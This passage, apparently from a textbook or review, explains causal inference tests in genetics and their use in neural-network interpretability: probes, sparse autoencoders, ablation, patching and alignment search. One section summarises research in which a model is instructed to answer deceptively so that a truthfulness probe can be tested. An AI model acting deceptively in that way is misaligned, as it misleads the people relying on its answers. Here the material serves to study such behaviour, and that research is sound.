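AIC always names a winner, even if two models are almost tied or every model on the list is wrong. Millstein and colleagues' *causal inference test* was one response to this problem. It can end without a verdict, and it gives the causal verdict a p-value, which is the largest from its four conditions: three dependences among A, M and Y, and the comparison of M with artificial by-products of A. Taking the largest limits false verdicts because if any condition is false, the chance of passing all four tests is no higher than the chance of passing that one. Researchers then exchange M and Y and repeat the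 procedure to get a p-value for the reactive model:

| Causal p-value | Reactive p-value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Above 0.05 | Causal |
| Above 0.05 | Below 0.05 | Reactive |
| Above 0.05 | Above 0.05 | Neither |
| Below 0.05 | Below 0.05 | No call |

Millstein and colleagues compared this test with AIC and the older screening-off rule on 1,000 simulated crosses of 300 mice for each of six situations. Three of them show the differences best:

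| True situation | What the figures count | Causal inference test | Screening-off rule | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The genotype affects neither trait | False causal or reactive verdicts | 0% | 7% | 7% |
| A affects M and Y separately, and a hidden cause links them | False causal or reactive verdicts | 15% | 21% | 41% |
| M affects Y, and A also has a small direct effect on Y | Correct causal verdicts | 29% | 38% | 69% |

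The comparison is somewhat unfair to AIC, which could select only the causal, reactive or independent model, even though the full model is the right answer in the second situation. The causal inference test's advantage is also smaller than it looks, because it gave fewer correct verdicts as well as fewer false ones. Dividing the third row by the second gives 1.9 for this test and 1.7 for AIC, so its verdicts are only slightly more trustworthy than AIC's in this mix of situations.

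Millstein and colleagues also tried a stricter version of AIC, which required strong links between the genotype and both traits and accepted a verdict only if it recurred in more than 70 percent of resampled data sets. This version and the new causal inference test detected true causes about equally often when A had no direct effect on Y. On real data from a yeast cross, the causal inference test recovered seven of eight regulator genes that earlier experiments had confirmed.

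In simulations by Hemani and colleagues, adding enough measurement error to the true cause made the test favour the wrong direction, and larger samples gave smaller p-values for that wrong answer.

### The causal model selection tests

Chaibub Neto and colleagues took a different approach and asked whether the best model's lead over each rival is larger than chance would explain. Their *causal model selection tests* build on a method by Quang Vuong (1989). For each animal, one calculates how much better model 1 fits than model 2, as a difference in log-likelihood. If s is the standard deviation of these differences across n animals,

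z = ½ (AIC₂ − AIC₁) / (s√n).

A small total lead that is consistent across animals can be more convincing than a large one that comes from a few. To receive a verdict, a model must significantly beat all three rivals, so its p-value is the largest from the three comparisons. At most one model can pass, because two models can't significantly beat each other. The null hypothesis is that two models are equally close to the truth, so the test remains valid even if neither is true.

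The tutorial for their software works through a simulated cross of 100 animals in which one trait, y1, affects two others, y2 and y3. With y1 as M and y2 as Y, the AIC is 259.1 for the causal model, which is the true one. It compares with its rivals as follows:

| Rival | AIC | Half the AIC difference | s | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 292.9 | 16.93 | 0.512 | 3.31 | 0.0005 |
| Independent | 295.2 | 18.05 | 0.602 | 3.00 | 0.0014 |
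| Full | 261.0 | 0.95 | 0.033 | 2.85 | 0.0022 |

The causal model's p-value is therefore 0.0022. In the last row, the full model fits slightly better, with a log-likelihood 0.05 higher, and the causal model scores better only because AIC penalizes the full model's extra parameter. The z is large because the two models make nearly identical predictions for every animal, which makes s tiny.

With normal data, the AIC version's z statistic for the causal model against the full one is roughly (1 − Λ/2) / √Λ, where Λ is the likelihood-ratio statistic for A's direct effect on Y. If the causal model is exactly true, z exceeds the required 1.645 only about 40 percent of the time, however many animals the study has. Under BIC, which has a larger penalty, it does so about 72 percent of the time with 112 animals and 85 percent with 1,000. A causal verdict is also weak evidence against a small direct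 effect. If the true partial correlation of A and Y given M were 0.10, the causal model would still beat the full one under AIC about 24 percent of the time with 112 animals.

The tutorial's other pairs show how the methods can disagree. For y1 and y3, AIC correctly selects the causal model over the full one (254.8 to 256.4), but the AIC-based test is inconclusive, with a p-value of 0.09. The BIC-based test gives a p-value of 0.01 and correctly selects the causal model.

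y1 affects both y2 and y3, which don't affect each other. Because the comparison of y2 and y3 leaves out y1, y1 acts as a hidden cause, and AIC correctly favours the full model. The causal inference test gives p-values of 0.027 for y2 affecting y3 and 0.0008 for the reverse. At a threshold of 0.05 both pass, so the test gives no verdict. At the stricter threshold of 0.01 only the second passes, so the verdict is that y3 causes y2, which is false.

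Chaibub Neto and colleagues also provide two variants of the test. One counts the animals for which each model fits better, which finds more true effects but makes more mistakes. The other accounts for the correlation among the three comparisons, which arises because they use the same animals.

### Precision and power

Chaibub Neto and colleagues compared the methods on data simulated from five causal structures, with 112 and 1,000 animals. They measured power, the share of all tests that gave a correct verdict, and precision, the share of verdicts that were correct. AIC, BIC and the causal inference test had higher power but lower precision than the new tests. All the methods did well on simple causal and independent structures. When there were hidden causes, the older methods gave many false verdicts, while the new tests tended to give no verdict. The hardest structure was one in which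 A affects Y both directly and through M.

They then checked the methods against real experiments in yeast. In each of 247 existing experiments, researchers had removed one gene and recorded which other genes changed their activity. A separate cross of two yeast strains supplied genotypes and gene activity for 112 offspring. For 135 of the removed genes, activity in the cross was linked to a DNA variant that could serve as the anchor. Pairing each of these genes with others linked to the same place in the genome gave 31,975 possible effects to test. A causal verdict counted as correct if removing the first gene had changed the activity of the second.

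The ranking was the same as in the simulations. AIC, BIC and the causal inference test found the most true effects but also made the most false predictions and had low precision. The new tests had higher precision at every significance level. Precision improved for all the methods when the researchers considered only the 28 removed genes whose activity depended on a nearby variant. Such a variant is more likely to act on the gene first and on the other genes through it.

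Gene-removal experiments that didn't depend on any method's predictions are a fairer check than removing only the genes that a method has classified as causes. They are still imperfect, because removing a gene entirely is a much larger change than the natural variation in the cross. Removal could reveal effects absent from the cross or trigger compensation that hides real ones.

The better method depends on the cost of follow-up experiments. A laboratory that can afford to alter only a few genes should want a short list with few false positives, even if the list misses most of the true causes. If altering a gene is cheap, a longer list with more false positives may lead to more discoveries.

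## What observed activations can show

Each layer of a neural network computes its activations from those of the layer before, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. Running the same prompt twice therefore gives the same activations and probabilities, apart from rounding differences. So *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats a network as a causal model in which all the randomness comes from the choice of input.

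### Why determinism defeats the tests

Let A be the complete prompt, M any activation, and Y the probability that the network assigns to some answer. A determines M, so A screens off M from Y even if M produces the answer. The independence of M and Y given A is therefore not evidence for the independent model.

If M is a whole layer, the independence that the causal model predicts also holds automatically. For example, the layers after layer 10 compute the output from layer 10's activations alone, so those activations screen off the prompt and all earlier layers from the output. M must include the activations at every token position, because later layers can combine information from different positions. Layers 9 and 11 also screen off everything before them, so the result doesn't show which layer matters or which part of it.

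The prompt and the layer thus screen each other off from the output. *Factored space models* (2024) shows that no causal graph implies exactly this pattern of independences. Its example is a list of numbers, their mean, and a third variable equal to the mean plus noise. The list and the mean screen each other off from the third variable. A causal graph that implied this would also imply that the third variable is independent of both, which it isn't. A layer and a probe's reading of it likewise screen each other off from the output if the later layers use only what the probe reads.

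Exact cancellation has been proved to have probability zero in linear models, and *From probability to causality in probabilistic logic programming* (2026) cites a corresponding proof for yes-or-no variables. Neither proof covers neural networks, whose variables are deterministic. Deterministic variables have only the probabilities 0 and 1, and they frequently violate faithfulness.

The tests can be informative if A and M are coarser. A might be a single attribute of the prompt, such as whether a request is harmful, and M a single number, such as a probe's reading. Across many prompts, M then varies among harmful requests, and A varies among prompts with similar values of M. Any result may not hold for a different distribution of prompts.

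However, the leftover variation in M now comes from the rest of the prompt, which can also affect Y by other routes. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an earlier layer encodes a concept that affects both a later layer's activations and the refusal those activations predict.

### Two directions that always agree

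A *direction* in a layer is a weighted combination of its activations, so a prompt has one value along each direction. Consider a toy network with two directions, h₁ and h₂, of which only h₂ feeds the output:

- h₁ = 0.6A + 0.8U
- h₂ = 0.6A + 0.8U
- Y = 0.5h₂ + other influences

A is the attribute the experimenter varies, U is the rest of the prompt's relevant content, and the other influences are unrelated to both. All the variables have variance 1. The values along the two directions are equal on every prompt, so their correlation is 1.

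With h₁ as M, the correlations are 0.6 between A and M, 0.5 between M and Y, and 0.30 between A and Y, the same as in the running example with mice. M screens off A from Y, the four-condition rule classifies M as causal, and with 200 prompts the causal model's AIC is 38.7 lower than the independent model's. But raising h₁ by one unit doesn't change the output, while raising h₂ by one unit changes it by 0.5.

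The verdict is wrong because U affects both h₁ and Y, and A affects Y by a route that bypasses h₁. The two errors cancel exactly, as in the earlier example of a by-product that no test could expose. That cancellation depended on a coincidence between effect sizes, but this one happens because the network holds two copies of the same information.

Fitting both directions together doesn't separate their effects. The equation Y = wh₁ + (0.5 − w)h₂ + other influences fits the data equally well for any number w, so the effect of h₁ could be 0, 7 or −3. A regression that penalizes large weights would give each direction a weight of 0.25, but only because an even split minimizes the penalty.

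If the copies differ slightly, enough data can reveal which one matters. If h₁ and h₂ have a correlation of 0.9, about 130 prompts would give an 80 percent chance of detecting that h₂ still predicts Y once h₁ is known. With a correlation of 0.99, it would take about 1,190. Near-copies are common in other fields too. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) gives the example of climate measurements at neighbouring grid points, and notes that faithfulness can fail among the components of a group even when it holds between groups.

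*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which two internal switches each copy a yes-or-no input, and the output is on if either switch is on. Observed data fit equally well whether the output depends on the first switch, the second or both. Turning on one switch at a time while the input is off settles the question, because the output then comes on, but turning off one at a time doesn't, because the other switch keeps the output on.

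Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found the same ambiguity in trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network computed whether exactly one of two inputs was on, using two hidden layers of three neurons each. Several parts of the network could each reproduce its behaviour perfectly, and each part had several valid interpretations. More than one explanation remained even when an explanation had to predict the results of swapping internal states between inputs.

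### Discovery scores for sparse autoencoders

Large networks may contain thousands of directions worth testing, and researchers often find them with a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations at one token as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Here h is the list of activations, b is a constant, the d's are the directions, and the z's are their strengths, most of which are zero. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction of h and penalizes using many directions at once. Researchers call each direction, together with its strength, a *latent*. One autoencoder for the language model Gemma-2-9B reconstructs 3,584 activations using 131,072 latents, about 32 of which are active at a typical token.

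Researchers usually label a latent by reading the texts that activate it. As Joshi and colleagues point out, a label that correctly predicts when a latent is active doesn't show what the latent does. Training also doesn't guarantee that the latents are the only set of concepts that would reconstruct the activations.

To find the latents behind a behaviour, researchers often rank them by how strongly they correlate with it across prompts, then intervene on the highest-ranked ones by steering or ablation. *Steering* adds some of a latent's direction to the activations, and *ablation* sets the latent's strength to zero. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) examines whether such rankings can predict the effects of these interventions.

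Their proof that observed data generally can't determine the effect extends the argument about w in the toy network. Let F(h) be the output for activations h, and let x₁ be the activations on one observed prompt. Choose a direction ζ perpendicular to every difference between observed activations, and define a second function:

F*(h) = F(h) + ζ · (h − x₁)

The added term is zero on the observed prompts, so F and F* give the same outputs there. Any score based only on these activations and outputs, such as a correlation, a difference in averages or a probe's weight, is therefore the same for both. But adding u to the activations has an effect that is larger by ζ · u under F* than under F. Unless u is a linear combination of the observed differences, ζ can be chosen to give this intervention an effect of any size, positive or negative.

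This condition matters in practice because there are far fewer prompts than activations. Guo and colleagues group prompts by task, answer and length, which leaves at most eleven test prompts in a group. The differences between their activations span at most ten directions out of thousands. For the typical latent, more than 99.9 percent of the steering vector's length lay outside that span. More varied prompts would cover more directions, so the proof does not show that observation always fails.

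Researchers can still learn the effect, since they have the network's weights and can rule out F*. Guo and colleagues use the weights to calculate the *gradient*, the rate at which the output changes as each activation changes. They predict the intervention's effect by multiplying the gradient by the intervention's change in activations and averaging over prompts. They compare this with a linear probe's prediction, which is the probe's slope multiplied by the average change in activations.

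Three small examples from their paper show why the predictions differ. The last column here adds the actual average effect of the full intervention:

| Activations | Output | Intervention | Probe's prediction | Gradient's prediction | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h is −1 or 1, equally often | h³ | Add 1 to h | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| h₁ and h₂ always equal | h₂ | Add 1 to h₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| h is 0 or 2, equally often | h²/4 | Set h to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

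In the first row, the probe fits a straight line through two points on a curve and misses how steep the curve is there. In the second, it attributes the effect of h₂ to the copy of h₂. In the third, the output is most sensitive on the prompts where the intervention is largest. The gradient estimate accounts for this but holds the sensitivity constant all the way to zero, so it is twice the actual effect. The probe's estimate happens to be exactly right. A gradient is reliable only for small changes, so its predictions need checking against real interventions.

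Guo and colleagues ran these checks on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. For latents with large probe weights, small amounts of steering typically produced 0.25 to 0.76 percent of the effect the probe predicted. The gradient's predictions were almost exact, as expected for small steps. When the steering matched a latent's highest observed activation, the gradient still nearly always predicted the right direction of change. At five times that amount, the error was usually more than half the size of the predicted change.

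Ablation is a harder test because the change isn't chosen to be small. Among ablations that had some effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91 to 97 percent of cases, depending on the model, compared with 17 to 35 percent for the probe. Part of this difference arises because the probe uses only the last token. It therefore predicts no effect for latents that are active only at earlier tokens, and Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as wrong. Probes that averaged over all the tokens avoided most of this problem but still overstated the effects overall.

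A high rank can also be misleading for a single prompt. Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 34.9% of the time (a probability of 0.349). Ablating the latent that one method ranked first hardly changed this probability. Ablating the latent it ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, although this second ablation altered the activations only a quarter as much. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

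The more general evidence comes from ablating sets of up to ten latents per task on new prompts. For every combination of model and task, ablating sets selected by gradient had a larger average effect than ablating sets selected by correlation, rank tests or probe weights. Correlations therefore seem useful for listing candidates but poor for deciding which ones to alter.

### Comparison with random networks

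A probe can succeed even on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations while scanning its brain. A standard analysis found activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

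The paper proposes a similar check for neural networks. Researchers replace a trained network's weights with random ones, apply the same method of analysis, and repeat this B times. The p-value for the original finding is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. Twenty are enough to get below 0.05.

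The choice of baseline changed the results of three probing experiments. One trained probes on the activations of BERT, an older language model, to tell positive from negative film reviews. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on random networks. Another trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. Only probes on BERT's middle layers beat those on random networks, and by much less than they beat a simple baseline.

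The third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small model. Here the random networks kept the trained *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45 percent of the variance in location. After the random layers, this fell to about 38 percent. The trained model's final layers did clearly better, so training had added some geographical structure beyond what was in the embeddings.

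Random networks do so well because their activations still depend on the input. A review containing "dreadful" produces different activations from one containing "delightful", even if the weights are random, and a probe can learn to use the difference. Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. The paper cites Heap and colleagues (2025), who found apparently interpretable latents in transformers (the usual type of language model) with random weights.

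This test can show whether training created the information a probe finds, but not whether the network uses it. A trained network could use information that was already in the embeddings, and a probe would then do no better on the trained network than on a random one. Training could also create a signal that predicts the output without affecting it, like h₁ in the toy network. A nonsignificant result is only weak evidence that training added nothing, and in the film-review experiment the advantage over random networks tended to grow in later layers.

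### When a network's predictions respect screening off

Screening off can also be a property of the data that a network learns to predict. In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) trained 45 transformers, each with 4,051 parameters, on artificial sequences generated by a common cause. Each sequence had three symbols in random order, one for a "parent" variable and two for its "children", and each variable was either plus or minus. A child matched its parent with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on which of three sets of symbols the sequence used.

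The parent screens off the children from each other, so a network that has seen the parent and one child should predict the other child from the parent alone. Mohammadpour and Franke changed one symbol at a time and measured how much probability moved between the possible next symbols. Changing the first child's value moved no more probability than the networks' ordinary prediction error. Changing the parent's value moved 0.56 on average, close to the correct figure of 0.60.

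The networks' predictions thus respect screening off, but any accurate predictor's would too. Given the parent's value, the correct prediction is the same whichever value the first child has, so the network's two predictions can't differ by more than the sum of their errors. A network also couldn't learn from the sequences which variable is the cause, since a chain from one child through the parent to the other would produce the same sequences. Mohammadpour and Franke accept this limit, and they distinguish the causal process that generated the data from the one inside the network.

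To study the second process, the researchers withheld training examples in which the parent came after both children for one set of symbols. If children match their parent 80 percent of the time, one plus child makes a plus parent 80 percent likely, and two make it 94 percent likely. In the withheld cases, the networks combined the evidence in the right direction but gave two agreeing children too little weight. This suggests that the networks had learned to combine evidence on the other symbols and applied that method imperfectly to these.

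Mohammadpour and Franke then looked for the internal signal behind these predictions. They found a direction along which the activations were positive when the children seen so far favoured a plus parent, negative when they favoured a minus parent, and near zero when two children disagreed. A later step that rescales the activations made the prediction stronger after two agreeing children than after one.

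Finally, they altered the activations along this direction and checked how the networks' predictions for the parent and the child changed. If the signal works as a belief about the parent, and children match their parent 80 percent of the time, then raising the probability of a plus parent to 90 percent should raise the probability of a plus child to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 percent. The two predictions approximately followed this rule, most closely when children matched their parent 90 percent of the time. So the signal is a cause of the predictions in these small networks, which the screening-off result alone could not have shown.

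## Checking a causal claim by intervening on a network

Neural networks are much easier to experiment on than mice, where finding out whether a gene makes the animals fat can take months of breeding and feeding. As Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction*, researchers can measure and change every activation in a network exactly. They can also rerun a prompt with a single number altered, so any change in the output is due to that alteration. The hard part is choosing what to alter and working out what the result implies.

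### Four ways to intervene

To ablate a direction, researchers remove whatever the activations contain along it. If h is a layer's list of activations and u is a direction of length 1, the prompt's value along u is u · h, and the network continues from

h′ = h − (u · h)u.

Ablating a *subspace*, a set of perpendicular directions, means subtracting one such term for each direction. *Mean ablation* sets the value to its average over many prompts instead of zero. Ablating a direction should change the output if the output depends on that direction, and should leave it the same if the direction is epiphenomenal.

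*Patching* replaces an activation with the one the network computes for another input. Suppose a base prompt asks for the capital of France and a source prompt asks for the capital of Italy. Researchers run the source prompt, save the activation, then run the base prompt with the saved activation in place of its own. The model should now answer "Rome" if the activation carries the country to the output, and still answer "Paris" if the activation is a by-product. Patching is a more demanding test than ablation because the causal claim has to predict the new answer.

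In steering, researchers choose the size and sign of α, replace h with h + αu, and run the rest of the network. If u is a causal direction, small positive and negative values of α should move the output in opposite directions.

Consider again the toy network in which h₁ and h₂ are equal on every prompt but only h₂ feeds the output, Y = 0.5h₂ + other influences. Let both be 1 on the base prompt and −1 on the source prompt, with the other influences at 0:

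| Intervention on the base prompt | Output if applied to h₁ | Output if applied to h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ablate | 0.5 | 0 |
| Patch from the source prompt | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Steer by adding 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Any of the three interventions separates the two directions, which no amount of observation could do.

*Distributed alignment search* is useful when researchers have a hypothesis about the network's algorithm but don't know where the network stores the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, apply it to a network that receives two pairs of items and must answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One hypothesis is that the network first computes V, whether the first pair matches. The search then works as follows:

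1. Choose a base input and a source input. In the base, both pairs match, so the answer is "yes". In the source, the first pair doesn't match.
2. Work out what the hypothesized algorithm would answer for the base if V came from the source. Here it would answer "no".
3. Rotate the layer's activations into new coordinates, replace a few of them with the source's, rotate back, and let the network continue.
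4. Adjust the rotation, but not the network, until the network's answers match the algorithm's on many such pairs of inputs.
5. Measure how often they match on new pairs. This is the *interchange-intervention accuracy*.

If an algorithm's variables and the matching parts of the network respond to interventions in the same way, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network. If nothing in the layer has V's causal role, no rotation should score well. But even an inert direction scores 50 percent if half of the swaps wouldn't change the algorithm's answer anyway.

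### Information that a probe can read but the network may not use

In *When and How Long?*, Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) asked language models how many days separate two dates, such as 15 March and 22 June. In layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B, a probe recovered a date's position in the year almost perfectly (R² = 0.98). They ablated the probe's directions and compared the result with other ablations in the same layer. One of these removed a four-dimensional subspace. They used 232 prompts to search for the directions whose removal did the most damage, and tested the resulting subspace on a separate 100. Before any ablation, the model answered 42 percent of the questions correctly.

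| Removed from layer 1 | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The probe's directions | 0.6 |
| A random four-dimensional subspace (average of 25) | 0.04 |
| The four directions along which activations vary most | 18.5 |
| The four-dimensional subspace from the search | 42 |

The search gave similar results in three other models, where removing the subspace cut accuracy from 44 to 0 percent, 51 to 0 percent, and 51 to 6 percent.

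The null result for the probe is fairly convincing, because two other methods designed to erase information that a linear probe can read didn't reduce accuracy either. But when Fadnavis and colleagues amplified a sparse-autoencoder latent aligned with the probe, the model began listing months. So the probe's directions seem to be epiphenomenal for counting days, though they may still affect other outputs.

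It is less clear what the four-dimensional subspace does. Fadnavis and colleagues call their method distributed alignment search, but it searches for the subspace whose removal does the most damage and never swaps activations between inputs. It therefore finds something the answer depends on, which might not be the number of days. After the ablation, the model's replies no longer began with a number. Latents aligned with the subspace responded to forms of the verb "to be", which appear in the questions. The subspace may carry the form of the question as much as the calculation. When the researchers reworded the questions, removing the subspace lowered the score by only 9 points, from 17.5 percent to 8.5.

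The ablation didn't simply break the model, since accuracy stayed at 100 percent on 80 addition problems and 80 counting problems, though it fell from 37.5 to 27.5 percent on questions about what remains after removing some items. But the random subspaces are too weak a control, because removing one took away about 4 percent of the activations' length, compared with 19 percent for the subspace from the search. Removing the four directions of greatest variation is a stricter control, and it did almost half as much damage as removing the subspace from the search. A better test would be to replace the activations in that subspace with those from a prompt with different dates and check whether the model gives the answer for those dates.

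Fadnavis and colleagues also report that the probe's directions are at 88 degrees to the damaging subspace, about what one would expect for two random subspaces of a 2,304-dimensional activation space. This adds little to the ablations, because the directions of greatest variation were at 87 degrees to the same subspace and removing them still caused a drop of 18.5 points.

Tiwari and colleagues controlled better for the size of the disturbance in their study of a truthfulness probe. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, then ranked latents by alignment with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both rankings, though fewer than one would be expected by chance. Removing the 16 latents best aligned with the probe removed 13.9 percent of the activations' length and flipped about 6 percent of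 answers. Removing 16 latents that ranked high on both lists removed only 5.7 percent of the length but flipped 12 percent of answers. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so neither a larger disturbance nor garbled output explains the difference. When they ranked the latents on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap in flipped answers was smaller, at 12.2 percent against 8.5 percent.

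Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18 percent of answers. Unlike the calendar probe, this probe found a direction the model uses, even though most of the latents best aligned with that direction have little effect.

The evidence that the direction represents truth is weaker. In a test on 800 statements, removing the 16 shared latents changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Part of this imbalance arises because the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements. Still, 12 percent of the "True" answers flipped, compared with 4 percent of the "False" ones, and accuracy fell from 40 to 33 percent. Removing a direction that merely favours the word "True" could have a similar effect.

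In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) looked for a signal of correctness that different language models share. They gave 14 models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They trained a probe to predict from one model's activations whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to another model. The transferred probes were right 66 percent of the time. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9 percent of the time, and probes tested against shuffled labels scored 55 percent. Ablating the probe's subspace changed only 1.5 percent of answers, and Usama and Chang conclude that the shared signal is epiphenomenal.

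The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The probes beat the better baseline by only three points, so there may be little shared signal to remove. Only five of the 800 problems were solved by all 14 models, which Usama and Chang acknowledge limits the ablation. If the test covered those five problems in 14 models, 1.5 percent is about one changed answer out of 70. When they included all 224 problems that at least ten models had solved, the rate rose to 5.5 percent, which they describe as a small but consistent causal contribution. They also assumed that the signal lies in a linear subspace.

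Usama and Chang also ablated single *attention heads*, the components that move information between tokens. Removing one head changed up to 63 percent of a model's answers on 30 problems. But removing a head disrupts everything it does, so the result isn't evidence about correctness in particular. Changed answers may also be the wrong outcome to measure, because a signal that a problem looks easy could affect how confidently a model answers without affecting which answer it gives.

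### Misleading ablations

An ablation can have no effect because the network has a backup, as with the earlier pair of switches, either of which could keep the output on. The effects of components ablated together can also cancel. When Tiwari and colleagues removed increasing numbers of the shared latents, the proportion of flipped answers peaked at 31 percent with 96 removed and fell to 10 percent with all 126 removed, because the last ones pushed answers the other way.

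The network may also use the variable even though the probe has found the wrong direction. The best probe may subtract background noise, like the earlier decoder of brain activity. Suppose the activations are x₁ = S + N and x₂ = N, where N is the noise, and the network's output is x₁. The probe x₁ − x₂ recovers S perfectly, but ablating its direction leaves both activations equal to N + S/2, so half of S's effect on the output remains. Ablating x₁ would remove all of it. This happens because the probe's direction depends on how the activations vary together, while the effect of an ablation depends on how later layers use them. Researchers can partly check for this problem by training a new probe after the ablation. If the new probe can still read the variable, the ablation didn't remove it.

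Positive results can mislead too, because an intervention may push the network into states that no input produces. Let the toy network's output be

Y = 0.5h₂ + 10(h₁ − h₂)².

Since h₁ and h₂ are equal on every prompt, the second term is always zero in normal use. If both are 1 and a researcher ablates h₁, the output jumps from 0.5 to 10.5. By the interventionist definition, h₁ does affect Y, but this effect plays no part in how the network responds to real prompts. Patching in h₁ from a prompt where it is −1 distorts the output more, raising it to 40.5. The values h₁ = −1 and h₂ = 1 each occur on real prompts, but never on the same one.

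It helps to keep changes small, compare them with control changes of the same size, and check that the model still performs well on other tasks. Patching both directions together would also avoid the problem here, because it gives −0.5, the source prompt's own output.

### Direct and indirect effects

A change in the prompt (A) can affect the output (Y) through a component (M) and by other routes, and patching can separate the two. Let a be a clean prompt and a′ a corrupted version of it. Y(a) is the output on the clean prompt, M(a′) is the component's activation on the corrupted one, and Y(a, M(a′)) is the output on the clean prompt after patching in M(a′). Adding and subtracting this last quantity splits the total effect in two:

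Y(a) − Y(a′) = [Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))] + [Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′)].

The first bracket is the *indirect effect*, the part that passes through M, because only M changes. The second is the *direct effect*, the part that bypasses M, because M stays at its corrupted value while the rest of the network changes. Measuring the effect through M in the corrupted run instead, as Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′), may give a different answer.

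For example, let M and the rest of the network, B, each be 0 on the corrupted prompt and 1 on the clean one, with Y = 2B + 3M + 4BM:

| | M corrupted | M clean |
|---|---|---|
| **Rest of the network corrupted** | 0 | 3 |
| **Rest of the network clean** | 2 | 9 |

Corrupting M in the clean run lowers the output by 7, from 9 to 2. Restoring M in the corrupted run raises the output by only 3. The two effects differ by 4 because M's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network. This difference is called an *interaction*.

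Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that patching in transformers generally mixes the two. Researchers usually patch a corrupted activation into a clean run, which measures

indirect effect = pure indirect effect + interaction.

The *pure indirect effect* is the one that they would get by restoring the clean activation in a corrupted run, and the interaction is

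Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′, M(a)) + Y(a′).

Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured these quantities in GPT-2 small, using prompts like "Ana and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a book to", which the model should continue with "Ana". In the corrupted versions, no name appeared twice. The outcome was the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one, averaged over 1,000 pairs of prompts.

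Restoring attention head L9H9 raised the outcome by 2.575, the largest pure effect among the model's 144 heads. Corrupting the same head in a clean run lowered the outcome by only 0.294, because the interaction was −2.281. The head ranked twelfth by the usual method, so a researcher with less data might have called it epiphenomenal.

Measuring only the pure effect causes different mistakes. Nine heads that help the model detect and use the repeated name all ranked in the top 26 by the usual method, but only one ranked that high by the pure effect. The corrupted prompts contain no repeated name, so restoring one of these heads alone has little effect. Researchers should therefore treat a variable as epiphenomenal only if it has no effect in either direction, and even then it might matter once other components are removed. One backup head's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 after the researchers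 ablated the group of heads that normally supplies the name.

Interactions between groups can be larger still. Ablating the 26 heads that earlier research had identified as responsible for the task lowered the outcome by 4.75, but ablating all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating the other 118 heads lowered the outcome by 1.44 when the 26 were intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the 26 were already ablated, because the 118 then pushed towards the wrong name.

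The interaction is large when the component and the rest of the network both change a lot between the two prompts and the later computation is strongly curved:

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H δ_B.

Here δ_M and δ_B are the changes in the outputs of M and of the rest of the network, and H is the average matrix of second derivatives of the later computation. If everything after M is linear, H is zero and the two ways of patching give the same result.

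They also agree when the prompts are very similar. In a task where the corruption only switched a word between singular and plural, the two rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.996. When the corruption removed the repeated name, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. But similar prompts can make the usual method miss components. When the corruption swapped the two names, so that one still appeared twice, the method's top 26 no longer included any of the four "induction" heads, which are among the nine above.

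### Alignment maps that can fit anything

Distributed alignment search normally allows only rotations or similar linear maps, so it may miss variables that a network encodes nonlinearly. More flexible maps could find these variables, but Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, placing no limit on the map makes any algorithm for a task a causal abstraction of any network that solves it.

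The proof assumes that different inputs always produce different activations. An unrestricted map can then identify the input from the activations, as a lookup table would, compute V for it and put V in the coordinates that the researchers will swap. After the swap, these coordinates come from the source and the others from the base. The map then turns the mixture back into activations, and it can produce any that make the later layers give the algorithm's answer. The proof assumes that such activations exist for every possible answer. The network therefore passes every swap test, even if it never computed V itself. The remaining assumptions are that the possible inputs are countable, as they are for text, and that the network has enough layers and neurons to match the algorithm's steps in order.

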